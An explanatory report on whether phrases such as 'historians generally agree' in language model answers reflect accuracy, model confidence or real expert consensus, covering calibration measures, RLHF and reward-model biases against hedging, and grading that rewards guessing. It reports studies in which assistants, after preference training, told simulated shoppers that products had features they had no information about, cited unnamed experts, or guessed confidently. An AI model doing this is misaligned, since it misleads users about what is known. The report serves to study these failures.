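# Epistemic status markers in language model output: do phrases such as "historians generally agree" signal calibrated certainty or imitate it?

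## What does a phrase such as "historians generally agree" claim?

Epistemic markers are words and phrases, such as "probably", "certainly", "records show" and "historians generally agree", that indicate how certain, well supported or widely accepted a claim is. People use them in conversation, journalism and scholarship. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them too. A chatbot asked why the Great Depression lasted so long will often include such phrases in its answer, and a reader who cannot check the history has to decide how much to trust the phrases.

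A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates the phrase "historians generally agree" in the same way as the claim that follows it, and can produce the phrase whether or not anyone has surveyed historians.

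### Kinds of marker

The linguistic study of hedging began with Lakoff (1973), who asked in *Hedges* how true it is that a penguin is a bird. Most of the speakers he consulted found this less true than "A robin is a bird", and he concluded that membership of a category comes in degrees. He used the name "hedges" for words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy", such as "sort of", "technically" and "strictly speaking". For example, "sort of a bird" describes a chicken better than a robin. Hedges in this original sense adjust how well a thing is said to fit a category, and they have little to do with the speaker's confidence.

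Later linguists tied the term more closely to the writer's confidence. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, defines a hedge as any wording that shows either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The second part of this definition includes writers who are quite sure of their claims. Hyland finds three motives for hedging in academic prose: to state an uncertain result precisely, to protect the author's reputation if the result proves wrong, and to be courteous to colleagues by letting them judge the result. Only the first motive concerns how likely the claim is to be true.

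In this report, a hedge is a marker that weakens commitment to a claim, and a booster is one that strengthens it. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) calls these weakeners and strengtheners, and adds evidential markers, which indicate where the information came from. Among evidential markers, "I heard" usually lowers a reader's trust and "two recent studies demonstrate" usually raises it. Some name their source ("Wikipedia says") and some leave it vague ("they said").

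A consensus claim reports the opinion of a group of experts. The nearest category in the older literature is the "appeal to shared knowledge", which Hyland (2008) describes in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*. His example is a biology paper stating that tillage "is well known to disrupt hyphal networks", the threads of fungi in soil. Such appeals are rare in research writing. Hyland counted about 0.5 per 1,000 words in 240 papers from eight disciplines, compared with 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters. He also treats them as a way of drawing the reader in, since few people like to dispute what everyone supposedly knows. Unlike "well known", "historians generally agree" names the group said to hold the view, so one could check the claim by asking them.

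The examples below all use the same claim, about the Smoot-Hawley tariff, a 1930 American law that raised duties on imports.

| Kind | Example | What the marker adds |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain statement) | The tariff worsened the Depression. | Nothing |
| Hedge | The tariff probably worsened the Depression. | Weaker commitment |
| Booster | The tariff certainly worsened the Depression. | Stronger commitment |
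| Evidential marker | Trade records show that the tariff worsened the Depression. | A source |
| Consensus claim | Economic historians generally agree that the tariff worsened the Depression. | A report of expert opinion |

A consensus claim normally also works as a booster, because readers tend to believe what they are told experts agree on.

### A claim about historians

"Historians generally agree that p" is a statement about historians, and it can be true when the historical claim p is false, or false when p is true.

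Whether such a phrase presupposes the truth of the claim that follows depends on its verb. Linguists call verbs that do, such as "know" and "realise", factive. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto give the example "He realizes Madrid is the capital of France", which misfires because Madrid is not the capital of France. "He believes Madrid is the capital of France" is acceptable because a person can believe something false. "Agree" behaves like "believe", so historians can all agree on a claim and be wrong.

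Whaples (1995) measured agreement among economic historians directly in *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?*, by mailing a questionnaire with forty propositions to 178 randomly selected members of the Economic History Association. The answers showed consensus on some issues and substantial disagreement on many others, including the causes of the Great Depression.

Economic historians seem to agree that the Smoot-Hawley tariff did harm. RemNote's *Great Depression*, a student study guide that summarises a survey of American economic historians, lists this among the propositions with strong agreement. The guide is a second-hand account, but if it is right, the last sentence in the table is true because of what economic historians think.

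Economists and historians dispute the effect of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and regulation. Whaples asked both groups whether its policies, taken as a whole, "served to lengthen and deepen the Great Depression". According to *Economists v. Historians on the New Deal and the Great Depression* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, about half of the economists agreed, some of them with provisos, and so did 27% of the historians. A chatbot would misreport the survey if it wrote that "economists who study the period generally agree that the New Deal prolonged the Depression", or that they generally agree it did not. Whether the New Deal prolonged the Depression doesn't depend on how many economists or historians think it did.

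The phrase omits details that determine whether it is true. The same figures show that historians and economists gave different answers, so the truth of a consensus claim depends on whom the writer counts as a historian. It also depends on the cut-off. If roughly three-quarters of a group decline to endorse a proposition, some writers would call that general agreement against it, while others would require nine in ten. The date matters too, since a survey published in 1995 describes the profession at that time.

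The consensus in a field can also change. Hyland's 2005 article quotes a biology textbook on why different fungi fruit in a regular order. Biologists had argued that the larger and more elaborate fruit bodies simply needed longer to prepare. According to the textbook, one of the fungi, *Coprinus*, actually takes over by suppressing most of the others. If most mycologists once held the first view, then "mycologists generally agree" was an accurate description of their opinion at the time, even though the explanation was wrong.

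### Three things a marker might track

A marker in a model's answer could track three different things. The first is accuracy, or whether the claim is true. The second is the model's intrinsic confidence, or how strongly the model favours the claim, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. The third is evidential support, which is the quantity, quality and agreement of the evidence and expert opinion behind the claim. "Confidence" here means a measurable regularity in a program's output and doesn't imply that the program feels sure.

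Consistency in a model's answers, truth, and agreement among people often go together. A model will name Paris as the capital of France every time, Paris is the capital, and nobody disputes it. But one can easily occur without the others.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives "I'm confident the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" as an example of a confident error. The capital is Dodoma. The phrase "I'm confident" might still have correctly reported the model's state, if the model gave the same wrong city every time it was asked. Conversely, every atlas lists Ngerulmud as the capital of Palau, but a model trained on few sentences about Palau might name a different town each time. That model would need to hedge to report its state correctly, even though experts don't disagree about the answer.

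The most confusing case is a model that is confident, and right, that a field is divided. A model might write "Economic historians disagree about whether the New Deal prolonged the Depression" on every attempt. Whaples's survey is good evidence that this sentence is accurate, so it needs no hedge, even though the claim that the New Deal prolonged the Depression has only mixed support. "Economic historians may disagree" would be worse, because it would express doubt about a dispute that the survey documented. If the model instead writes "The New Deal may have prolonged the Depression", a reader can't tell from "may" whether the model's answers vary or historians disagree.

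Human writers also mix these things together, and they add motives unrelated to any of the three. A sociologist told Hyland, for the 2008 article, that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and models express doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note that speakers strengthen a statement to persuade, hedge it to be polite, and hedge more when they address someone of higher status. Hyland's 2005 article reports that hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines, because a textbook presents most of its claims as accepted fact. A biologist who switches from writing articles to writing textbooks will drop many of her hedges without having become more certain.

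### Calibration and faithful calibration

Researchers have separate measures for whether a marker tracks accuracy and whether it tracks intrinsic confidence, and the similar names invite confusion.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues put the condition this way: if a model gives its answers a confidence of 0.45, then 45 out of 100 of them should be correct. In symbols,

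P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every level c.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes expected calibration error as the standard measure of how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts answers into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Calibration has to be measured over a batch of answers, because whether a single answer marked "70% sure" is right or wrong doesn't show that 70% was the wrong number.

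Phrases need a further step because "probably" is not a number, and people disagree about what numbers such words represent. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Researchers therefore score a sentence's decisiveness, or how certain it sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines decisiveness as the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from the language alone. People can assign these scores, but in practice another language model often does.

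Faithful calibration is the match between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, and the truth of the claim plays no part in it. *MetaFaith* (2025) splits a response into its separate assertions and scores it as

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the assertions.

The paper's example is the response "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two assertions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first has a decisiveness of 0.95 and a confidence of 1.0, and that the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, because the model nearly always gives 1961 when asked. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.4, their average is 0.225, and the response scores 0.775. It falls short of 1 mainly because "possibly" expresses less confidence than the model has in 1961. Obama was born in 1961, but the score would be the same if he hadn't been.

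To score a model on a set of questions, researchers give each level of confidence equal weight, so that a model cannot do well merely by sounding certain on mostly easy questions. Both *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) give 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence and 1 as the score for a perfect match. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that words every claim with full certainty scores exactly 0.5, because the average distance between its confidence and 1 is 0.5. But a model that attached the same phrase, with a decisiveness of 0.5, to every claim would score 0.75, even though readers could learn nothing about its confidence from the wording. A score somewhat above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model's wording follows its confidence.

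A model could be well calibrated on questions of fact and express its own confidence faithfully, yet still misreport what historians think, because neither measure involves expert opinion. Testing a consensus claim requires comparing the whole statement "historians generally agree that p" with an outside record of opinion in the field, such as Whaples's survey or the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which grade findings by evidence and agreement.

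### How much a phrase tells the reader

Suppose a model discusses 200 historical claims, 100 settled among historians and 100 disputed. It attaches "historians generally agree" to 80 of the settled claims and 60 of the disputed ones. Someone who checked only the settled claims might think the model was fairly careful.

The reader's problem runs the other way: they see the phrase and want to know whether the claim is settled. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the phrase appears on claims that deserve it than on claims that do not:

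likelihood ratio = (80/100) / (60/100) = 1.33.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the phrase carries no information about whether a claim is settled. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that a claim is settled before the reader sees the phrase gives the odds afterwards. Here the odds are 100 to 100, or 1, before and 1.33 to 1 after. Counting gives the same answer, since the phrase appears on 80 settled claims and 60 unsettled ones. A claim with the phrase is therefore settled 57% of the time, compared with 50% for all claims.

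Seven percentage points is not much for a phrase that sounds like a poll result. If the model had used the phrase for only 8 of the disputed claims, the ratio would be 10, and 80 of the 88 marked claims, or 91%, would be settled. Someone reading only about settled history could not tell the two models apart, because they differ only in how often they use the phrase for disputed claims.

In the original example, the phrase's absence is more informative than its presence, though few readers would notice the absence. Of the 60 claims without the phrase, 20 are settled and 40 are disputed, so the chance that an unmarked claim is settled drops to 33%.

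How reliable the phrase seems also depends on the mix of questions. If 90 of every 100 claims people asked about were settled, the same model would mark 72 of those and 6 of the 10 disputed ones, so 92% of the marked claims would be settled. A reader who ignored the phrase would already expect 90%.

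## How do language models come to use these phrases?

How often a model's use of an epistemic marker is justified depends on how the model came to use that marker. Developers build chatbots in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of human writing. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the base model until it answers questions in ways that people approve of. The model learns its epistemic markers in pretraining, and post-training changes how often it uses each one. In most experiments so far, training on human preferences has led models to hedge less and make more confident statements.

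### Predicting text

During pretraining, a program feeds the model a passage and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that the author actually wrote. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the author's token becomes a little more probable. Over billions of passages this reduces

loss = − average of log P(next token | preceding text).

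The training loss has no term for truth or expert opinion. If authors often write "historians generally agree" in overviews of famous wars, the model lowers its loss by giving the phrase a high probability in any text that resembles such an overview. If authors also tend to save the phrase for questions that historians have settled, the model can learn some of that pattern too, but only as far as the surrounding text helps predict when they use it.

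Genre matters as well as topic. Hyland found that textbooks contain far fewer hedges than research articles, so a base model should hedge less when it continues a textbook-like passage about fungi than when it continues a journal article about the same fungi.

Prediction also leads models to state things they have little basis for. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It shows that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least as high as the share of them that occur only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Sentences about birthdays normally end in a date, so a wrong answer will usually look just like a right one.

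### Markers placed in the prompt

In their 2023 paper, *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues tested what models had learned about these phrases. They worked mainly with GPT-3, an OpenAI model several generations old, so the results don't describe current systems. They gave the model trivia questions followed by the start of an answer containing one of 50 markers, such as "What is the capital of Belarus? I'm sure it's...", and the model had to continue the text.

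GPT-3 answered less accurately after confident openings than after hedged ones, even though people who say they are sure are more often right. Across four sets of questions, it answered 47% correctly after hedges and 40% after boosters. On one set, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Most of the loss in accuracy came from factive verbs. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named only 14% of capital cities correctly, although many other openings led to a perfect score on the same cities. On one of the sets, GPT-4 showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with 82% correct after hedges and 79% after boosters.

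To find out why, Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in the Stack Exchange portion of the Pile, a public collection of training text. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites.

| Phrases | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People with a problem used boosters such as "I'm sure" more often than people offering a solution, who used more hedges such as "I think". Someone asking for help might write "I'm sure it's a simple error" when they can't find the error. Someone answering might write "I think you meant to write..." to correct a stranger politely. A model that has learned this pattern could associate "I'm sure" with writers who don't have the answer.

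The same thing happened with numbers. On one set of questions, GPT-3 was right 57% of the time after "I'm 90% sure it's", and its accuracy usually fell when the stated certainty was 100%. In a sample of 100 posts containing "100%", the figure was used to express uncertainty in 22, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and complete certainty in only three.

This explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation. The counts cover four phrases on one family of websites, and nobody retrained a model on altered text to see whether the effect went away. The researchers did rule out one alternative, that the boosters were just less familiar wording, since familiarity had almost no correlation with accuracy. The experiment also tests what a model does after someone else supplies a marker, whereas a reader needs to know when the model will produce one itself.

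### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) counted the phrases that models generate on their own. They trained a model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity to the early twentieth century. The texts included histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist sutras, medical works and poems. The model had 318 million parameters and no post-training, so any expression of doubt had to come from learning to predict text.

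They first checked whether the model responded differently to real and invented history, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = e^(− average of log P(token | preceding text)).

Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 30 means that, on average, the model predicted each token about as well as picking at random from 30 candidates.

The researchers wrote three sets of 92 prompts. The first set described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi. The second described invented events, such as a Tang emperor sending the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added a fiction to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination, which he did in 1057, and then presenting the court with the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented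 ones (2.39 times as high) and 132.8 for the mixtures. None of the complete real prompts appeared more than once in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them.

Chen and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence of factual knowledge. A more cautious reading is that the model had learned which people, places and deeds occur together. Perplexity measures how unexpected the wording is, and a text can be unexpected without being false. Either way, the model's probabilities contained a signal that could have guided its hedging.

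The model's wording didn't follow that signal. The researchers generated 30 to 50 continuations per question and counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These appeared in 8.3% of continuations for familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% for unfamiliar kinds, such as those about modern inventions. When asked what the internet is, the model produced what looks like a Qing dynasty order about manufacturing trials.

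The reason seems to be court etiquette. Officials in the old texts often open with "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model reproduced the formula when a question resembled one put to a minister. It had no formula for questions about the internet, so it continued in an official style.

During training, the perplexity ratio between real and invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 on a small set of prompts, but the share of uncertainty phrases on unfamiliar questions moved between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend.

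The researchers repeated the tests on four English models from OpenAI's old GPT-2 family and three Japanese models. None used uncertainty phrases significantly more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The English models used them in roughly 3% to 6% of continuations for both kinds of question, and the Japanese models in less than 1%. The largest English model continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". Chen and colleagues attribute the low Japanese rate to the encyclopedic style of Wikipedia, though the Japanese models were also trained on a large collection of web text.

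The findings have several limits. The largest model had 1.56 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The 8.3% and 3.5% figures are averages over seven checkpoints (copies of one model saved during a single training run). Each copy resembles the one before it, so these are not seven independent tests, and the researchers call the reversal only suggestive. The English comparison used 30 questions and the Japanese one only ten, too few to rule out a modest difference. Counting keywords also misses doubt expressed in other words.

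The authors conclude that models need explicit training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), before they can say "I don't know" appropriately, but they didn't train any models with RLHF. Their experiment shows that a few small models didn't learn to hedge in the right places from prediction alone. It can't show whether a much larger base model would, or whether RLHF would teach models to do so.

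### How a reward model changes phrasing

RLHF trains an assistant to produce answers that people prefer. Developers usually start by training the base model on examples of good answers. They then have it generate two or more answers to the same question and ask people, known as annotators, which answer is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. Its training adjusts the scores so that they predict the annotators' choices, commonly through the formula

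P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

The assistant then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, to keep the text fluent. If training works perfectly, each answer ends up with a probability proportional to

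starting probability × e^(score / β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty for change.

For example, suppose the starting model answers a question with "probably" 40% of the time and plainly 60% of the time, giving the same answer in both cases. Suppose also that annotators slightly dislike "probably", that the reward model scores the plain version one point higher, and that β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the plain version by e², or about 7.4, so the hedge appears about 8% of the time. This happens even though training added no information about the question, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

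Now suppose that on harder questions, where the starting model's answers vary, it hedges 80% of the time, and the same training cuts this to 35%. Hedges were twice as common on hard questions as on easy ones before training and are about four times as common afterward, so each remaining hedge is a stronger sign that the question is hard. Plain statements become a weaker sign that the question is easy, because they were three times as common on easy questions as on hard ones and are now only 1.4 times as common. Since most answers are now plain, a reader usually learns less from the wording than before.

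By this arithmetic, a mild dislike of hedges among annotators can lead training to remove most of them, including those on questions where the model's answers vary. The calculation assumes that the reward model marks down every hedge by the same amount and that training reaches the ideal result, and neither is true in practice.

### Do annotators and reward models dislike hedges?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of overconfidence by comparing three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained with RLHF. When prompted to express certainty, the first two used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF version used more boosters than hedges. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models. The chat models were trained on example answers before RLHF, so the Llama 2 comparison can't separate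 the effects of the two, but the GPT-3 comparison suggests that RLHF is the source.

The researchers then examined a public reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that builds open chatbots. They gave it questions about capital cities, paired with responses such as "I think it's". Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. If these scores follow the formula above, annotators would be expected to choose plain wording over hedged wording more than 99% of the time.

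Human annotators had a much weaker preference than the reward model. The researchers searched the human preference data that OpenAssistant had used to train the model, and found hedges in 4.47% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with boosters. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). So these annotators had a mild bias against hedges but didn't favour certainty, and the reward model seems to have exaggerated that bias. The comparison is rough, because the reward model was tested on short replies about capital cities, while the annotators judged longer texts.

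The annotators may also have had good reason to reject some hedged texts. Writers hedge more when they know less, so a hedged answer may be a worse one. Separating the two explanations requires keeping the answer the same and changing only the wording.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading public ranking. They scored each answer twice, once directly ("The answer is...") and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also set out how an ideal reward model should rank the results:

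r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

Here r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and +U means the answer expresses uncertainty. If the question asks for the capital of Palau, "Ngerulmud" stated directly should score highest, followed by "Ngerulmud" with a hedge, the wrong answer "Koror" with a hedge, and finally "Koror" stated directly.

None of the five reward models followed this order reliably. The researchers measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. When they added the hedge to only the correct answer, this accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

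| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer, maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 5.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.7% |

An ideal reward model would reach 100% in the last column. The four newer models almost always scored the confident wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong answer. The pattern was weaker on some other subjects, and on one set of general-knowledge questions the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

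The first row is the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested. It has the smallest penalty of the five, partly because it was no better than chance on the maths problems to begin with and so had little accuracy to lose. The newer reward models still have the problem.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty by finding a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct wording, and subtracting it. The average loss of accuracy fell to less than two points for every model, and the models' average score on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. All five models then favoured direct wording where they had ranked the answers correctly, and favoured the hedge in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set where they had ranked them incorrectly. This suggests that the reward models contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate,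 but that a general bias against hedges had masked it.

The study tested only one hedge, and a softer one such as "probably" might lower the score less. It also didn't train any assistants with these reward models, so it didn't measure how much of the bias an assistant would pick up.

### Training an assistant to please shoppers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares assistants before and after RLHF. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In the main experiment, an assistant helps a customer in a simulated shop. The customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant's information about the cheapest product indicates that it has the feature, indicates that it lacks the feature, or leaves the question open. Another language model then judges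 what the assistant has claimed.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, before and after RLHF.

| Assistant's information about the feature | Claims it is present | Conveys that it is unknown | Claims it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

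The middle row is the most relevant to epistemic markers. Before RLHF, the assistant usually conveyed, correctly, that it lacked the information. Afterwards it did so less than a tenth of the time and usually told the customer that the product had the feature.

A model might do this because training had damaged its information about the products. To check, the researchers compared the assistant's claims with its internal belief, which they estimated by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability that the model gave to each option. They summarised the comparison in a Bullshit Index:

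BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief, from 0 to 1, in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. r is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index of 1 means they are unrelated.

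Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the index is 0.01. If it also claims that the third is true, the index rises to 0.34. If it claims that only the first and last are true, the index is 1, because its average belief is 0.55 both for the statements it calls true and for those it calls false. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score close to 0, because the formula ignores the sign of r. The index therefore measures indifference to the truth rather than lying.

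After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval: 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still had much the same beliefs about the products but had become less committed to reporting them.

They also counted "weasel words", which include vague claims of consensus such as "many experts say" and "widely considered". These increased by 26.8% in the shop and by about 10% on two other sets of prompts, one of them political. RLHF can thus make an assistant less willing to admit that it lacks information and more inclined to cite unnamed experts. The counts are rough because a language model did the labelling, and the human volunteers who checked a sample agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

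The main caveat is that Liang and colleagues trained their models for immediate user satisfaction, and customers are most satisfied in the moment when they hear that the cheapest product has everything they want. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. Developers who ask annotators to check facts would reward different behaviour, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and similar methods made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The experiment shows how far preference training can separate a model's claims from its beliefs, but it doesn't measure how far this has happened in any commercial chatbot.

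### Scores that reward guessing

Developers say they want models to express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The first version, from 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour, according to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. But a written aim can affect a model only through training examples, instructions and scores, and many of the scores developers care about reward something else.

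Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, are graded. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

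The researchers compare this to a student who bluffs in an exam. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that indicates when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The guesser will score higher, so a developer who picks models by score will choose it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks.

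In one example of the resulting behaviour, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Three different answers indicate very low intrinsic confidence, yet the model never declined to answer.

This argument is a better explanation of why models guess than of why they guess without hedging. If a grader checks only the date, "It's probably 3 July" gets the same score as "3 July". Right-or-wrong scoring therefore discourages leaving the question blank, but not adding "probably". Reward models like those Fein and colleagues tested are a more likely source of the pressure against "probably".

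### Penalties and blanket hedging

The obvious remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose that a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" still earns 0. An answer now earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > k / (1 + k).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90%. Under the larger penalty, a model that is rarely more than 90% likely to be right would learn to say "I don't know" to almost everything. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but such a model would be useless.

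Hedges bring a further difficulty. Suppose that a developer wants to forgive a mistake if the assistant has warned the reader, and chooses these scores:

| | Stated plainly | Stated with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 |

If a hedge doesn't lower the score of a correct answer but saves a point on a wrong one, the model scores highest by hedging every answer, even to easy questions such as what the capital of France is.

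To make a model hedge selectively, the developer has to penalize unnecessary hedges. Suppose a plain answer scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, while a hedged answer scores 0.5 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the plain version scores 2p − 1 on average and the hedged version scores 0.5p, so hedging is better only when p is below two-thirds. A model that could estimate p well would then hedge the answers that were most likely to be wrong.

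These numbers are invented and show only which behaviour each set of scores rewards. Real training may not find the highest-scoring strategy. The example still shows a gap in the ideal order that Fein and colleagues proposed. Under that order, a direct correct answer must score at least as high as a hedged one, so the two can score the same. The scores in the table satisfy the order and still reward a hedge on every answer. A hedge on every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to doubt.

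## Are confidently worded answers more often right?

In the simplest test of an epistemic marker, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers, sort the model's answers by their wording, and count how many in each group are correct. Answers with boosters have usually been right more often than answers with hedges, but the gap is often modest, and confident answers are often wrong.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes discrimination, which means that correct answers get more confidence than wrong ones, from calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose one model is right 30% of the time when it says "certainly" and 3% of the time when it says "maybe". It discriminates well, but a reader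 who took "certainly" at face value would usually be misled. Suppose another model is right 70% of the time and adds "I'm 70% sure" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its wording doesn't help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A chatbot that was rarely right

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied linguistic calibration, which they defined as whether the doubt or confidence a model expresses matches the likelihood that its answer is correct. They tested BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk and trained largely on Reddit conversations. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, it chose the feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material".

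Human annotators labelled BlenderBot's answers to trivia questions for correctness and for how confident they sounded. Of 3,793 answers, 1,062 sounded confident, and only 13.7% of those were correct.

That is very poor calibration, but BlenderBot's confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It got only 4.8% of all the questions right, and most of those correct answers were confident ones. The remaining answers must have been right a little over 1% of the time, so a confident answer was roughly ten times as likely to be correct as the rest.

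Mielke and colleagues then trained a second program to estimate, from BlenderBot's internal activity, the probability that an answer was right. If the estimate was high enough, the system worded the answer confidently. Otherwise it added a hedge. The share of confident answers that were correct rose to 38.9%, but the system gave only 72 confident answers. Of these, 28 were correct, compared with about 145 correct confident answers before. The new system therefore hedged most of its correct answers as well as nearly all its wrong ones.

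A version of the second program that was given only the question, not BlenderBot's answer, predicted correctness almost as well. It may have learned only which kinds of question BlenderBot tended to get wrong, such as those beginning with "who". Even so, the information needed for better hedging was available, and BlenderBot's wording reflected it poorly.

### Chatbots in 2023

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al.) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

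About 5% of the answers included an epistemic marker when the prompt contained only the question. That rose to 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 65% when it asked the models to express their certainty, so most of the markers in the study appeared because the prompt requested them.

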